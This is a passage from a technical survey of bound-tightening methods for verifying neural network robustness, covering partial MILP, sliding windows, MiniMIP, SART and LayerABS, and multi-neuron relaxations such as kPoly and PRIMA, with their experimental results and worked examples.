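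BaBSR scores the remaining ReLUs again after each split, so it has less need to predict joint effects than a partial MILP, which must fix its whole set of exactly encoded ReLUs before the solver starts. Hybrid MILP ranks all the candidates by their scores from one LP solution, encodes the minimum number for that layer exactly, and adds up to three more only if their scores exceed 0.01. Liao and colleagues justify this cutoff with the proposition, but a ReLU that scores just below 0.01 could still be useful in combination with those already chosen.

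### How many binary variables each score needs

To compare the scores, Liao and colleagues opened at most 30 ReLUs per target and measured the average width of the neuron bounds in the fourth layer of CNN-B-Adv. Opening 10 ReLUs chosen by solution-aware scoring gave the same average width as opening 22 chosen by global scores, and opening 4 gave the same width as opening 24 chosen by weight times width. Choosing ReLUs at random was the least effective.

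These figures come from a single CIFAR-10 image. On a second image, the global scores needed about three times as many binary variables as solution-aware scoring. The researchers report similar patterns on other images but give no figures for them. The averages cover many neurons, but the neurons are not independent tests because they share one network and one input box.

The comparison with weight times width also does not fully test the earlier method. The comparison allowed open ReLUs only in the layer just before the target, but the algorithm of Huang and colleagues encodes a few layers at a time and can keep binary variables in several of them. Some of the difference may therefore come from this restriction and not from the ranking.

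Solution-aware scoring needed half as many binary variables as global scores and was faster for any given precision, but less than twice as fast. This is because many of the ReLUs that global scores choose have no effect on the bound and add little to the running time. The running times of solution-aware scoring were also easier to predict. In a test on the output neurons for the first image, solution-aware scoring with 14 open ReLUs and global scores with 30 gave similar bounds, but the times with global scores ranged from 46.5 to 113 seconds and had about twice the variance.

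### Time and precision as K grows

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of K on the third layer of the 5×100 MNIST network, choosing open ReLUs from the first two layers with solution-aware scoring. This test used one image:

| Open ReLUs per target (K) | Time | Average width of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 5 | 15.7 s | 1.53 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.06 |
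| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (maximum) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Going from 10 to 20 open ReLUs multiplies the number of possible on/off patterns by 1,024, but the solver's time less than doubled. The exponential growth in time appeared only later. Between 20 and 29 open ReLUs, the time grew almost ninefold while the average width fell by just 0.14. Hybrid MILP opens 21 to 24 ReLUs in this layer. Opening 21 took 48 seconds and achieved 73% of the reduction in width from opening the maximum of 116, which took 55 minutes.

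The bounds on earlier layers also matter. In another test on the 5×100 network, Liao and colleagues computed the second layer's bounds with either LPs or partial MILPs. The third layer's bounds were much tighter when the second layer's came from partial MILPs. This supports making many small calls for hidden neurons instead of opening more ReLUs in a few calls for the outputs, though the test covers only one pair of layers.

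### Partial MILP compared with a full MILP stopped early

A verifier can also limit solver time as RefineZono does, by opening every unstable ReLU and stopping the solver early. On a deep layer of a small MNIST network, Liao and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same bounds for the earlier layers:

| Average width reached | Partial MILP | Full MILP stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 21 s (K = 6) | 407 s |
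| about 2.74 | 24 s (K = 7) | 606 s |

Partial MILP also did better on CNN-B-Adv, for the output neuron furthest from being certified on the first test image. It gave a tighter bound more than ten times faster than the full MILP, which had time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. Choosing ReLUs by global scores also beat the full MILP there, so much of the advantage comes from limiting the number of binary variables. Choosing them by weight times width levelled off at a much looser bound, because that method could encode ReLUs exactly only in the preceding layer.

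A score that is good for choosing the open ReLUs may be bad for ordering the solver's splits. On the same image, Liao and colleagues chose 60 ReLUs by solution-aware scoring and varied only the splitting order. Gurobi's own order took 306 seconds, and a fixed order by global score took 281. A fixed order by solution-aware score took 971 seconds and ended with a looser bound than the global order. Solution-aware scores describe the errors at one LP solution, but after a few splits the solver is working on subproblems with different solutions.

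## Restricting the solver to a few layers and fewer binary variables

A partial MILP still contains every layer before the target, so its LPs grow with depth even when few ReLUs are open. A verifier can shrink the program by encoding only the last few layers before the target and replacing the earlier layers with bounds it has already proved. This window of encoded layers moves through the network with the target.

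### What a window loses

The simplest replacement for the earlier layers is a box, which restricts each neuron at the start of the window to its own stored range. This is sound because every allowed input produces values within those ranges, so the program still permits everything the network can do.

But the box ignores how the neurons at the edge depend on each other. In the worked example with outputs A and B, the margin is x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25, and its true minimum is 1.25. Suppose the window starts at x₅ and x₆, with ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1], and encodes the next ReLUs exactly. The box allows x₅ = 0 with x₆ = 1. No input produces this pair, because x₅ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then x₆ is 0 too. At this point x₇ falls to 0, so the window's lower bound on the margin is only 0.25. An LP over the whole network gives a tighter bound of 0.75, even though it relaxes ReLUs that the window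 treats exactly.

Stored bounds on neurons inside the window can recover the lost precision. In the example, solving an earlier window, from the inputs to x₇, shows that x₇ ≥ 1. Adding this constraint prevents x₆ from exceeding x₅ and raises the bound on the margin to its exact value, 1.25. The verifier can also replace the box with linear constraints that link the window's edge to the inputs. DeepPoly's constraints raise the bound from 0.25 to 0.75 without using the bound on x₇.

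### Sliding windows

Divide and Slide, a 2020 algorithm by Huang and colleagues, starts with the ranges from interval propagation and the ERAN toolkit, keeping the tighter of the two for each bound. To recompute the range of a top-ranked neuron, it solves a MILP that covers only the previous s layers, with a box bounding the inputs to those layers.

The researchers measured how much the range of the correct class's score narrowed on four images per dataset, not how many images were certified. All their networks had some sigmoid activation functions, which are smooth curves that the MILP can only approximate. With s = 3 and four passes, the range shrank by 53% to 60% on an MNIST network with seven layers and by 57% to 80% on one with ten. The ten-layer network took four to five hours per image. On the largest network, with 87,394 neurons, they reduced s to 2 to keep the programs manageable,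 and the range shrank by only 2% to 4%. They attribute the smaller reduction to the shorter window, although this network also differed in size and dataset. Adding binary variables eventually makes the computed range exact if the window reaches back to the input, but may never do so if the window is shorter.

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) applies windows to ReLU networks. For a target in layer t and a horizon of H layers, the window starts at the outputs of layer t − H, or at the input if t is smaller than H. With four hidden layers and H = 2, the windows run from the input to layer 2, from layer 1 to layer 3, and from layer 2 to layer 4. Only the unstable ReLUs inside a window have binary variables. Each solver call ends after 30 seconds, or sooner if the bound proves the target's ReLU stable. The calls for one layer run in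 parallel, so a layer of 256 neurons takes at most a minute on 512 processor threads.

The researchers used the bounds in a final MILP on 85 MNIST problems from the annual neural network verification competition, allowing 20 minutes per problem. A problem counts as decided if the verifier certifies the property or finds a counterexample.

| Source of bounds | Problems decided | Average unstable ReLUs | Average total time |
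|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 37 | 634 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 62 | 302 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 61 | 269 | 346 s |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 79 | 102 | 202 s |
| MILPs over a rolling window | 80 | 102 | 155 s |

Solver bounds made a large difference here, but the window mostly saved time. The windowed bounds were even slightly narrower, with an average width of 12.4 compared with 12.9 for the full programs, presumably because the solver makes more progress on a smaller program in 30 seconds.

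But this was a mild test of windowing. The networks had two, four or six hidden layers, with H set to 2, 3 and 5 respectively. By the paper's formula, the window was shortened only for targets in the last hidden layer of the two deeper networks, where it left out just the first layer. Even so, the LP relaxation of the final problem gave an average lower bound of −24.8 with windowed bounds, compared with −0.6 with bounds from the full programs.

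A shorter window did much worse on the one problem the researchers examined closely, which had four hidden layers. With H = 2, the solver proved no ReLU stable in the third or fourth layer, whereas with H = 3 it proved almost as many stable as it did with the full programs. The rolling-horizon method then decided this problem within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had managed.

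### One small MILP per bound

*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts the exact layer at the input end of the network to address a weakness of back-substitution. Each ReLU's upper line touches the ReLU's graph somewhere, but the sum of several of these lines may not touch the sum of the ReLUs anywhere.

The small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] shows this. Back-substitution bounds the sum of its two ReLU outputs by x₁ + 2, which has a maximum of 3. Each ReLU's upper line is exact for some inputs, but the two lines are never exact for the same input, and their total error is always at least 1. If a verifier computes this minimum error, it can subtract it from the upper expression, leaving x₁ + 1. The bound then falls to 2, which is exact.

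Their full method, DeepMIP, uses a solver to find the minimum error each time back-substitution passes through a layer. A target in a deep layer therefore needs many solver calls. The lighter version, MiniMIP, makes one call per bound:

1. Back-substitute in the usual way until the expression contains only the outputs of the first hidden layer.
2. Maximise or minimise this weighted sum over the allowed inputs, with the first layer's ReLUs encoded exactly.

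MiniMIP encodes only the first layer exactly, so the MILP never has more binary variables than that layer has neurons, however deep the target neuron is. There is also no box approximation between the exact layer and the input. The bounds on second-layer neurons are exact if the solver finishes, but the bounds on deeper neurons still contain errors from relaxing the later layers.

Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in the MNIST test set. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time. They built MiniMIP on their own version of α-CROWN, so the difference between the MiniMIP and α-CROWN columns comes from the solver calls alone. PRIMA is a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons jointly.

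| Network | ε | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 207, 38 s | 504, 123 s | 581, 302 s |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 223, 88 s | 427, 252 s | 463, 452 s |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 349, 93 s | 652, 222 s | 709, 801 s |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 308, 257 s | 600, 462 s | 625, 1,121 s |

In total, MiniMIP certified 195 more images than PRIMA and more than twice as many as α-CROWN. It took about 2.5 times as long as PRIMA. On the two larger networks, α-CROWN, without a solver, certified about as many images as RefineZono had in 2019 at the same ε.

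### Which ReLUs need a binary variable

Windows and MiniMIP limit which layers contain binary variables. A rule about signs removes some of the remaining ones without loosening the bound.

When the solver minimises a target t = Σ wᵢyᵢ + b, where the yᵢ are the outputs of the ReLUs in the preceding layer and the zᵢ are their inputs, a ReLU with a positive weight wᵢ does not need a binary variable. The triangle relaxation requires yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ zᵢ, so at any feasible point yᵢ can be lowered to max(0, zᵢ), the exact ReLU output, without increasing t. The point remains feasible because yᵢ appears only in t and in its own relaxation constraints. The minimum is therefore the same with or without the binary variable.

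If wᵢ is negative, minimising t pushes yᵢ as high as possible. The triangle's upper edge allows values above the true output, so the bound may be too low without a binary variable. When the solver maximises t, positive and negative wᵢ swap roles.

This is why, in the worked example, the ReLU that produces x₆ needs a binary variable for the lower bound on x₇ but not for the upper one.

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) build an encoding on this rule in *SART*. They derive the rule by writing the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 and using the 1987 result that an LP can minimise a sum of absolute values exactly if their coefficients are positive. Liao and colleagues' solution-aware scoring relies on the same fact about the triangle relaxation.

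Each unstable ReLU in the last layer needs a binary variable for only one of the target's two bounds. With 100 such ReLUs, the standard encoding uses 200 binary variables across the two solver calls, one call per bound, while SART uses 100. The signs of the weights determine how SART's variables are split between the calls. For 20 unstable ReLUs with ten weights of each sign, the two calls have 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 on/off patterns. If all 20 weights are positive, they have 2²⁰ + 1, or about a million. Xu and colleagues suggest that balanced signs could make networks easier to verify, but say they have no experimental evidence for this.

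The rule doesn't extend to earlier layers, whose outputs affect other ReLUs as well as the target. Lowering one of those outputs changes the next layer's pre-activations and may raise or lower the target. The rule therefore removes a smaller fraction of the binary variables for deeper targets. If every layer has 100 unstable ReLUs, it removes half of them for a target in the second layer but only an eighth for one in the fifth. The rule especially suits MiniMIP, because the only ReLUs in MiniMIP's program appear directly in the sum that the solver optimises.

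### Whether the count is minimal

Xu and colleagues also state a minimality theorem that no sound and complete encoding can use fewer binary variables than SART unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but this assumption is too weak to support the theorem.

A solver can handle a MILP with K binary variables by solving at most 2ᴷ LPs. An encoding that saved ten more variables would divide this bound by 1,024, and one that halved the count in every layer would reduce it to 2^(K/2). Both bounds would still grow exponentially, so neither encoding would contradict P ≠ NP. If K grew no faster than the logarithm of the network's size, 2ᴷ would be polynomial, and the resulting polynomial-time method would contradict P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP therefore rules out a compact, quickly computed encoding that needs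 so few binary variables for every network, but it does not show that one variable per ReLU in the earlier layers is the minimum.

Some networks need fewer than one binary variable per ReLU. If two neurons always compute the same value, one binary variable can record the state of both. Three ReLUs with inputs x + 0.5, x and x − 0.5, where x lies in [−1, 1], switch on one after another as x increases. They therefore have only four on/off patterns, which two binary variables can encode.

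The paper's analysis does support the narrower claim that if a ReLU has the unfavourable sign, dropping its binary variable and keeping only the triangle can change the answer, as the lower bound on x₇ shows. That claim applies only to this way of encoding a ReLU. The problem with the theorem doesn't affect SART's soundness or its measured speed.

### LayerABS

Xu and colleagues combined the sign rule with a window in a complete verifier called LayerABS. It has three stages:

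1. Run DeepPoly on the whole network.
2. If that fails, encode the last k layers exactly and keep DeepPoly's linear constraints for the earlier ones.
3. If that also fails, encode the whole network exactly.

In the solver stages, LayerABS computes bounds layer by layer and treats each layer as if it were the last, so the sign rule applies at every step. The complete version uses k = 2. With two exact layers of equal size, the sign rule removes a quarter of the binary variables. Only stage 3 can report a counterexample. If stage 2 runs out of time, LayerABS stops without trying stage 3.

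The researchers trained six MNIST networks and tested 100 correctly classified images on each, at ε between 0.015 and 0.019 and with a limit of 2,000 seconds:

| Network | Stage 1 certified | Stage 2 certified | Stage 2 timed out | Stage 3 certified | Stage 3 counterexamples | Stage 3 timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×50 | 14 | 47 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 5×80 | 19 | 51 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
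| 6×100 | 32 | 49 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 9×100 | 28 | 54 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 10×80 | 43 | 45 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9×200 | 38 | 37 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stage 2 resolved between 37 and 54 images per network, or 55% to 79% of those DeepPoly left unresolved. Encoding the whole network certified 26 more images across the six networks, 22 of them on the two smallest. On the 9×200 network, no image reached stage 3 because stage 2 used up the time limit on every image it failed to certify.

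### How much the encoding contributes

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the sign rule alone by comparing SART with the standard encoding on ten networks, encoding each whole network exactly with no DeepPoly stage. Among images that finished in time, SART took 10.0% to 34.4% less time on average. With timeouts included, it took 1.8% to 23.5% less. SART also decided one to six more images per network. The 10.0% to 34.4% range may understate the benefit, since SART's average includes extra images that the standard encoding did not finish in time.

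The researchers then gave seven hard images a limit of 20,000 seconds. SART was faster on all seven, by 21% to 61%.

As the paper writes them, both encodings replace l and u with the single constant M. In the test by Tjeng and colleagues, this replacement made MIPVerify more than a thousand times slower. The sign rule is valid with either choice of constants, but the saving could be different in a well-tuned MILP, which would use the tighter l and u.

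The encoding matters less inside LayerABS. When Xu and colleagues ran LayerABS with each encoding, SART took 6.9% to 27.3% less time, excluding timeouts and images that DeepPoly had certified. Over all images, SART took 2.8% to 8.6% less time and decided at most two more images per network.

Most of LayerABS's advantage over a plain MILP on the 9×200 network comes from running DeepPoly first and limiting the exact encoding to a window of layers, rather than from SART. With the standard encoding, a MILP of the whole network certified 21 images, while LayerABS certified 74. Using SART raised these counts to 22 and 75.

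### The incomplete version and PRIMA

Without stage 3, LayerABS is an incomplete verifier. Xu and colleagues compared this version with PRIMA on the same six networks, using k = 3. Both verifiers started from DeepPoly and had 30 seconds for each MILP. Incomplete LayerABS certified one to seven more images per network than PRIMA and took 31.8% to 44.6% less time. The largest difference in images was on the 9×200 network, where LayerABS certified 86 in an average of 603 seconds and PRIMA certified 79 in an average of 886 seconds. On two networks the difference was only one image, so the time saved is stronger evidence for LayerABS than the gain in precision.

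The incomplete version also certified more images than the complete one on four of the six networks. The difference was only one or two images on three of them, but on the 9×200 network the incomplete version certified 86 images and the complete version 75. The complete version puts no time limit on individual MILPs, so a few hard neurons can use up the whole 2,000 seconds. The incomplete version stops each MILP after 30 seconds and moves on with a looser bound. It also encodes one more layer exactly, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

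## What tighter neuron bounds cannot repair

Even perfect neuron bounds sometimes leave a verifier unable to prove a simple property. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons that both have x as their pre-activation. The output subtracts one ReLU from the other:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x).

The output is 0 for every input. Both neurons have exact bounds of −1 and 1, so a solver call could not tighten them. But at x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows each ReLU to output anything from 0 to 0.5. Because each ReLU has its own triangle, one output can be 0.5 while the other is 0, so the LP's range for y is [−0.5, 0.5]. If the output weights were 100 times larger, the range would be [−50, 50], although the true value would still be 0.

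Refinement removes the error caused by loose ranges, but the error caused by losing the dependence between neurons remains however tight the ranges are. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, explains that single-neuron methods consider a separate worst case for each neuron in a layer, even when no single input produces all of those worst cases.

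Running an exact solver on y itself would give the right answer. By the sign rule from the previous section, encoding the first ReLU exactly gives an upper bound of 0, and encoding the second exactly gives a lower bound of 0. The problem arises when the verifier uses the solver only on the hidden neurons and then bounds the output with an LP.

### The single-neuron convex barrier

In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues described this limit and measured its effect in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and several other verifiers fit one framework, in which each activation function gets its own convex relaxation. The triangle is the smallest such relaxation of a ReLU, so none of these verifiers can do better than an LP that uses triangles throughout and takes its neuron bounds from LPs of the same kind.

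Some verifiers work on the dual problem, where every choice of the dual variables gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and search for the highest such bound. One dual method starts from the exact ReLU instead of a relaxation, but Salman and colleagues proved that its best possible bound equals the triangle LP's, so it cannot pass the barrier.

They then computed the best LP bounds on real networks by solving two LPs for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to certify, including those the network misclassifies. The MILP solver had a time limit of one hour per problem.

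| Training | ε | Misclassified or successfully attacked | MILP | Best LP | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With the fast dual method | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the ordinarily trained network, the best LP certified about nine percentage points more images than the fast method. The MILP solver certified 13 points more than the LP, so at least 13% of the test images were robust even though the LP could not certify them. The difference between the LP and the MILP was 27 points for the network trained on attacked images, and only about three for the one trained with the fast dual method.

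Salman and colleagues also estimated how large ε could be before a counterexample appeared, using ten images per dataset. On the MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that an LP could certify. Some of that gap may come from counterexamples that the attacks missed.

These results don't show how much error remains after MILP refinement, because the neuron bounds came from LPs and the study excluded combinations with exact solvers. MILP refinement can pass this barrier, as it did in the network with outputs A and B, but it doesn't always, as the example with two identical neurons shows.

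A tighter relaxation of each neuron doesn't solve that example either. Roth mentions relaxing a ReLU in terms of the previous layer's outputs instead of its own pre-activation. With only one input, this gives the same triangle, so the range of y stays at [−0.5, 0.5].

### Relaxing two neurons together

A verifier can recover some of the lost dependence by computing one convex relaxation for several ReLUs. Singh and colleagues did this in kPoly, a verifier built on DeepPoly. They illustrate it with the small network from earlier sections, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1]. Its pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its ReLU outputs are y₁ and y₂. For this pair, kPoly works as follows:

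1. **Bound the pre-activations jointly.** Back-substitution gives bounds of −2 and 2 on z₁ and z₂. It also gives bounds of −2 and 2 on their sum and difference, which equal 2x₁ and 2x₂. The pair (z₁, z₂) therefore lies in a diamond with half the area of the square that the separate bounds allow.
2. **Split the diamond into four cases**, according to which ReLUs are on. Within each case, both outputs are linear functions of z₁ and z₂.
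3. **Find the smallest convex set that contains all four cases.** This set keeps the lower edges of both triangles and adds the constraint 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 2, which makes the two upper edges unnecessary.
4. **Add the new constraint to the LP.**

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the new constraint is the same as y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, the exact bound that MiniMIP reached by calling a solver. In Singh and colleagues' version of the example, the next neuron computes y₁ + 2y₂. The triangle LP gives it an upper bound of 5. The joint constraint lowers that bound to the exact value, 4, which proves the property.

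The method also solves the example with two identical neurons. Back-substitution shows that the difference between their pre-activations is always 0, so their outputs are equal in both remaining cases and stay equal in the convex set.

Relaxing a whole layer this way is infeasible, because 200 unstable ReLUs have up to 2²⁰⁰ on/off cases. kPoly instead divides the layer into groups of k neurons. Each group needs 3ᵏ − 1 bounds on sums and differences and has up to 2ᵏ cases. For groups of five, kPoly relaxes each of the ten triples and combines the constraints. This takes less computation than relaxing all five neurons at once but is less precise.

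On the 9×200 MNIST network at ε = 0.015, kPoly certified 506 of the 950 correctly classified images, while RefineZono certified 316. kPoly was also faster, averaging 464 seconds per image compared with 860. Only part of this gain comes from grouping neurons, because kPoly also starts from DeepPoly, while RefineZono starts from the weaker DeepZ. kPoly refines neuron bounds as well, using MILPs for the second ReLU layer and LPs with the joint constraints for later ones.

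A test on the MNIST ConvSmall network better isolates the effect of grouping. Among the first 100 images, kPoly certified 20 when it relaxed each ReLU separately and 35 when it relaxed them in groups. The choice of groups mattered much less. kPoly normally groups the neurons with the largest triangles, but it still certified 34 images with random groups.

Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box containing the ten outputs of the 9×200 network. Compared with relaxing neurons separately, relaxing them in pairs made the volume about nine million times smaller, and relaxing them in triples made it 1.5 billion times smaller. Across the ten outputs, the average range became about five times narrower with pairs and eight times narrower with triples.

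The gains were smaller on networks trained for robustness. On four such networks, each of which classified 290 to 929 images correctly, kPoly certified 2 to 40 more images than DeepPoly.

### Overlapping groups

kPoly's groups are mostly disjoint. If it relaxes neurons 1 and 2 together and neurons 3 and 4 together, it may lose the dependence between 2 and 3. PRIMA, the verifier that Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PRIMA*, introduced, uses many small groups that overlap, usually of three or four neurons. A layer of 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible triples, so PRIMA limits how many neurons two groups may share. If two triples can share at most one neuron, there can be no more than 1,650 of them. Disjoint triples would number only 33.

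To handle this many groups, PRIMA needs a faster way to compute each convex set. Müller and colleagues demonstrate their method on the diamond from the previous example, with the extra constraint z₂ ≤ 1.2. PRIMA first splits it into the same four cases, then adds the outputs one at a time:

1. Take the two cases in which the first ReLU is on. Add y₂ to each, setting it to z₂ where the second ReLU is on and to 0 where it is off.
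2. Compute a convex set containing both cases. It has three dimensions: z₁, z₂ and y₂.
3. Do the same for the two cases in which the first ReLU is off.
4. Add y₁ to both sets, setting it to z₁ in the first set and to 0 in the second. Then compute a convex set containing both.

The result has the same joint constraint as before, 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 2. It also has the upper edge of the second neuron's triangle, y₂ ≤ 0.375z₂ + 0.75, which is no longer redundant.

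Computing the smallest convex set exactly takes exponential time as the number of dimensions grows. PRIMA uses a polynomial-time approximation that is exact in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, it may include extra points but never leaves out a point in the smallest set, so the constraints remain sound. Adding one output at a time keeps most of the work in fewer dimensions, which makes the procedure faster and more precise. The same procedure works for smooth activation functions if the verifier can bound them by straight lines in each case.

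Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA certified up to 20% more images than earlier verifiers on ReLU networks. When Zelazny and colleagues tested PRIMA on the 9×200 network, it certified 94 more images than kPoly had in 2019 at the same ε. MiniMIP and LayerABS, which encode some layers exactly, did slightly better than PRIMA. Joint relaxations and exact encodings are therefore competing ways to recover the same lost dependence.

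### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

Computing joint constraints for every layer can take more time than the tighter bounds justify. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They added their method to Marabou, a complete verifier that splits the problem into cases and uses DeepPoly for its bounds.

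The method first runs DeepPoly, then scores the neurons with a rule adapted from those used to choose splits in branch and bound. It picks the layer with the highest total score and takes its highest-scoring neurons.

For two neurons, the method takes the amounts by which their outputs exceed a chosen linear function of their inputs and combines them in four ways, by adding or subtracting each. For each combination, it computes a bound in each of the four on/off cases and keeps the loosest, which is valid for every input. LPs then use these constraints to tighten neuron bounds throughout the network. The process can repeat up to ten times before Marabou makes its first split. Marabou then goes back to DeepPoly alone, because repeating the joint relaxation for every subproblem would take too long.

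With this addition, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness problems, by proof or counterexample, compared with 202 without it, an increase of 49%. Shmuel and Katz also tested a version that grouped nearly all the unstable neurons. It solved only 94 problems within the limit of 235 minutes per problem, although it did best on one of the six networks.

The improvement depends heavily on the network. Of the 99 additional problems solved, 65 came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98. On another network, both versions solved 18. Three of the six networks used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero as ordinary ReLUs do, and the other three mixed several activation functions. The property also differed from the usual one, since it required every output to stay within a fixed distance of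 its original value. These differences make the 49% figure hard to compare with the results for kPoly and PRIMA.

### Taking cutting planes from a MILP solver

A MILP solver can give a fast verifier cutting planes as well as neuron bounds. Solvers add these planes, or cuts, to their LPs before and during branching. A cut is a linear constraint, such as 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 2, that holds whenever all the binary variables are whole numbers but rules out some points of the relaxation.

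Cuts can also contain the binary variables and link neurons in different layers. Suppose one neuron computes x and another computes x − 0.5, with binary variables a₁ and a₂. The second ReLU can be on only if the first is on, so a₂ ≤ a₁ is a valid cut. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately would allow a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.5 at x = 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that on some problems where the best neural network verifiers ran out of time, MILP solvers could finish quickly, sometimes without branching. They identified cuts as a crucial difference. Their method, GCP-CROWN, extends CROWN's back-substitution to use any linear constraint on the network's pre-activations, outputs and binary variables.

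It does this by giving each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0. If a cut has the form c ≤ 0, adding βc to the quantity being minimised cannot increase it at points that satisfy the cut, so any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the original quantity.

The network with two identical neurons shows how this works. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two ReLU outputs, so the quantity to minimise is y₁ − y₂. A valid cut is y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Adding β times its left side gives

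y₁ − y₂ + β(y₂ − y₁) = (1 − β)(y₁ − y₂).

Without the cut, the best lower bound from back-substitution is −0.5. With β = 0.5 it improves to −0.25, and with β = 1 it reaches 0, the exact value. A larger β loosens the bound again but keeps it valid. GCP-CROWN can therefore adjust its multipliers step by step and stop at any time, without an LP solver.

An ordinary MILP solver with branching switched off looks for cuts in the exact encoding on the CPU, while GCP-CROWN runs branch and bound on the GPU and uses the cuts to tighten its bounds. The solver doesn't have to finish the problem to be useful. Zhang and colleagues report that GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. It then became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2022 competition.

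A verifier can also derive constraints from its own branching. For example, once it has proved the property for every input with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, it can add a₁ ≤ a₂ to exclude that case from the remaining subproblems. This constraint removes real inputs, so it isn't strictly a cut, but the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs. Shmuel and Katz point out that methods that rely on branching can't improve the bounds before the first split.

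### Why joint relaxations are also incomplete

Larger groups of neurons give tighter relaxations, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that enlarging the groups does not always give exact bounds. The theorem covers even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, which uses the smallest convex set for all the neurons in each layer at once. For any number T, there is a network on which this relaxation's lower bound is at least T below the true minimum.

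Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer that outputs

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. When both first-layer ReLUs are on, u₁ + u₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. When only one is on, its output can be as high as 2. So (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The true minimum of the network's output is 1.

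Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. Constraints on later layers can't remove this point, because a layer-by-layer relaxation doesn't link those layers directly to the inputs. The lower bound is therefore 0, even with exact bounds on every neuron and a perfect joint relaxation of each layer.

Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not how common they are among trained networks. It is compatible with the large practical gains of kPoly and PRIMA.

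One way around the theorem is to add ReLUs to the network without changing the function it computes. Mao and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of well-chosen extra neurons is enough for a layer-by-layer joint relaxation to give exact bounds. The same approach doesn't work for the triangle relaxation. They cite an earlier proof that the triangle can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

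One such network computes x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The true maximum is 1, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5, so the LP's upper bound is 1.5. kPoly can't improve this bound because it groups only unstable ReLUs, and this network has just one. A relaxation that also includes x₂ can add the constraint max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound. Mao and colleagues show that a similar approach works for the maximum of any number of inputs.

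The other way is to partition the input set into convex pieces and relax the network separately on each. In the example with u₁ and u₂, cutting the input square in half at x₂ = 0 raises the lower bound from 0 to 2/3. Cutting it instead along the two lines where the first-layer ReLUs switch gives the exact value, 1, because the first layer is linear in each of the four pieces. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones to reach exact bounds.

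### What this means for exact solver calls

Binary variables partition the input set in the same way, since each on/off pattern covers the inputs that produce it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an exact solver call, although the solver may have to search exponentially many patterns. In the same example, a partial MILP gives the exact lower bound of 1 when both first-layer ReLUs have binary variables. If only one of them does, the bound stays at 0. By the sign rule, the four later ReLUs don't need binary variables.

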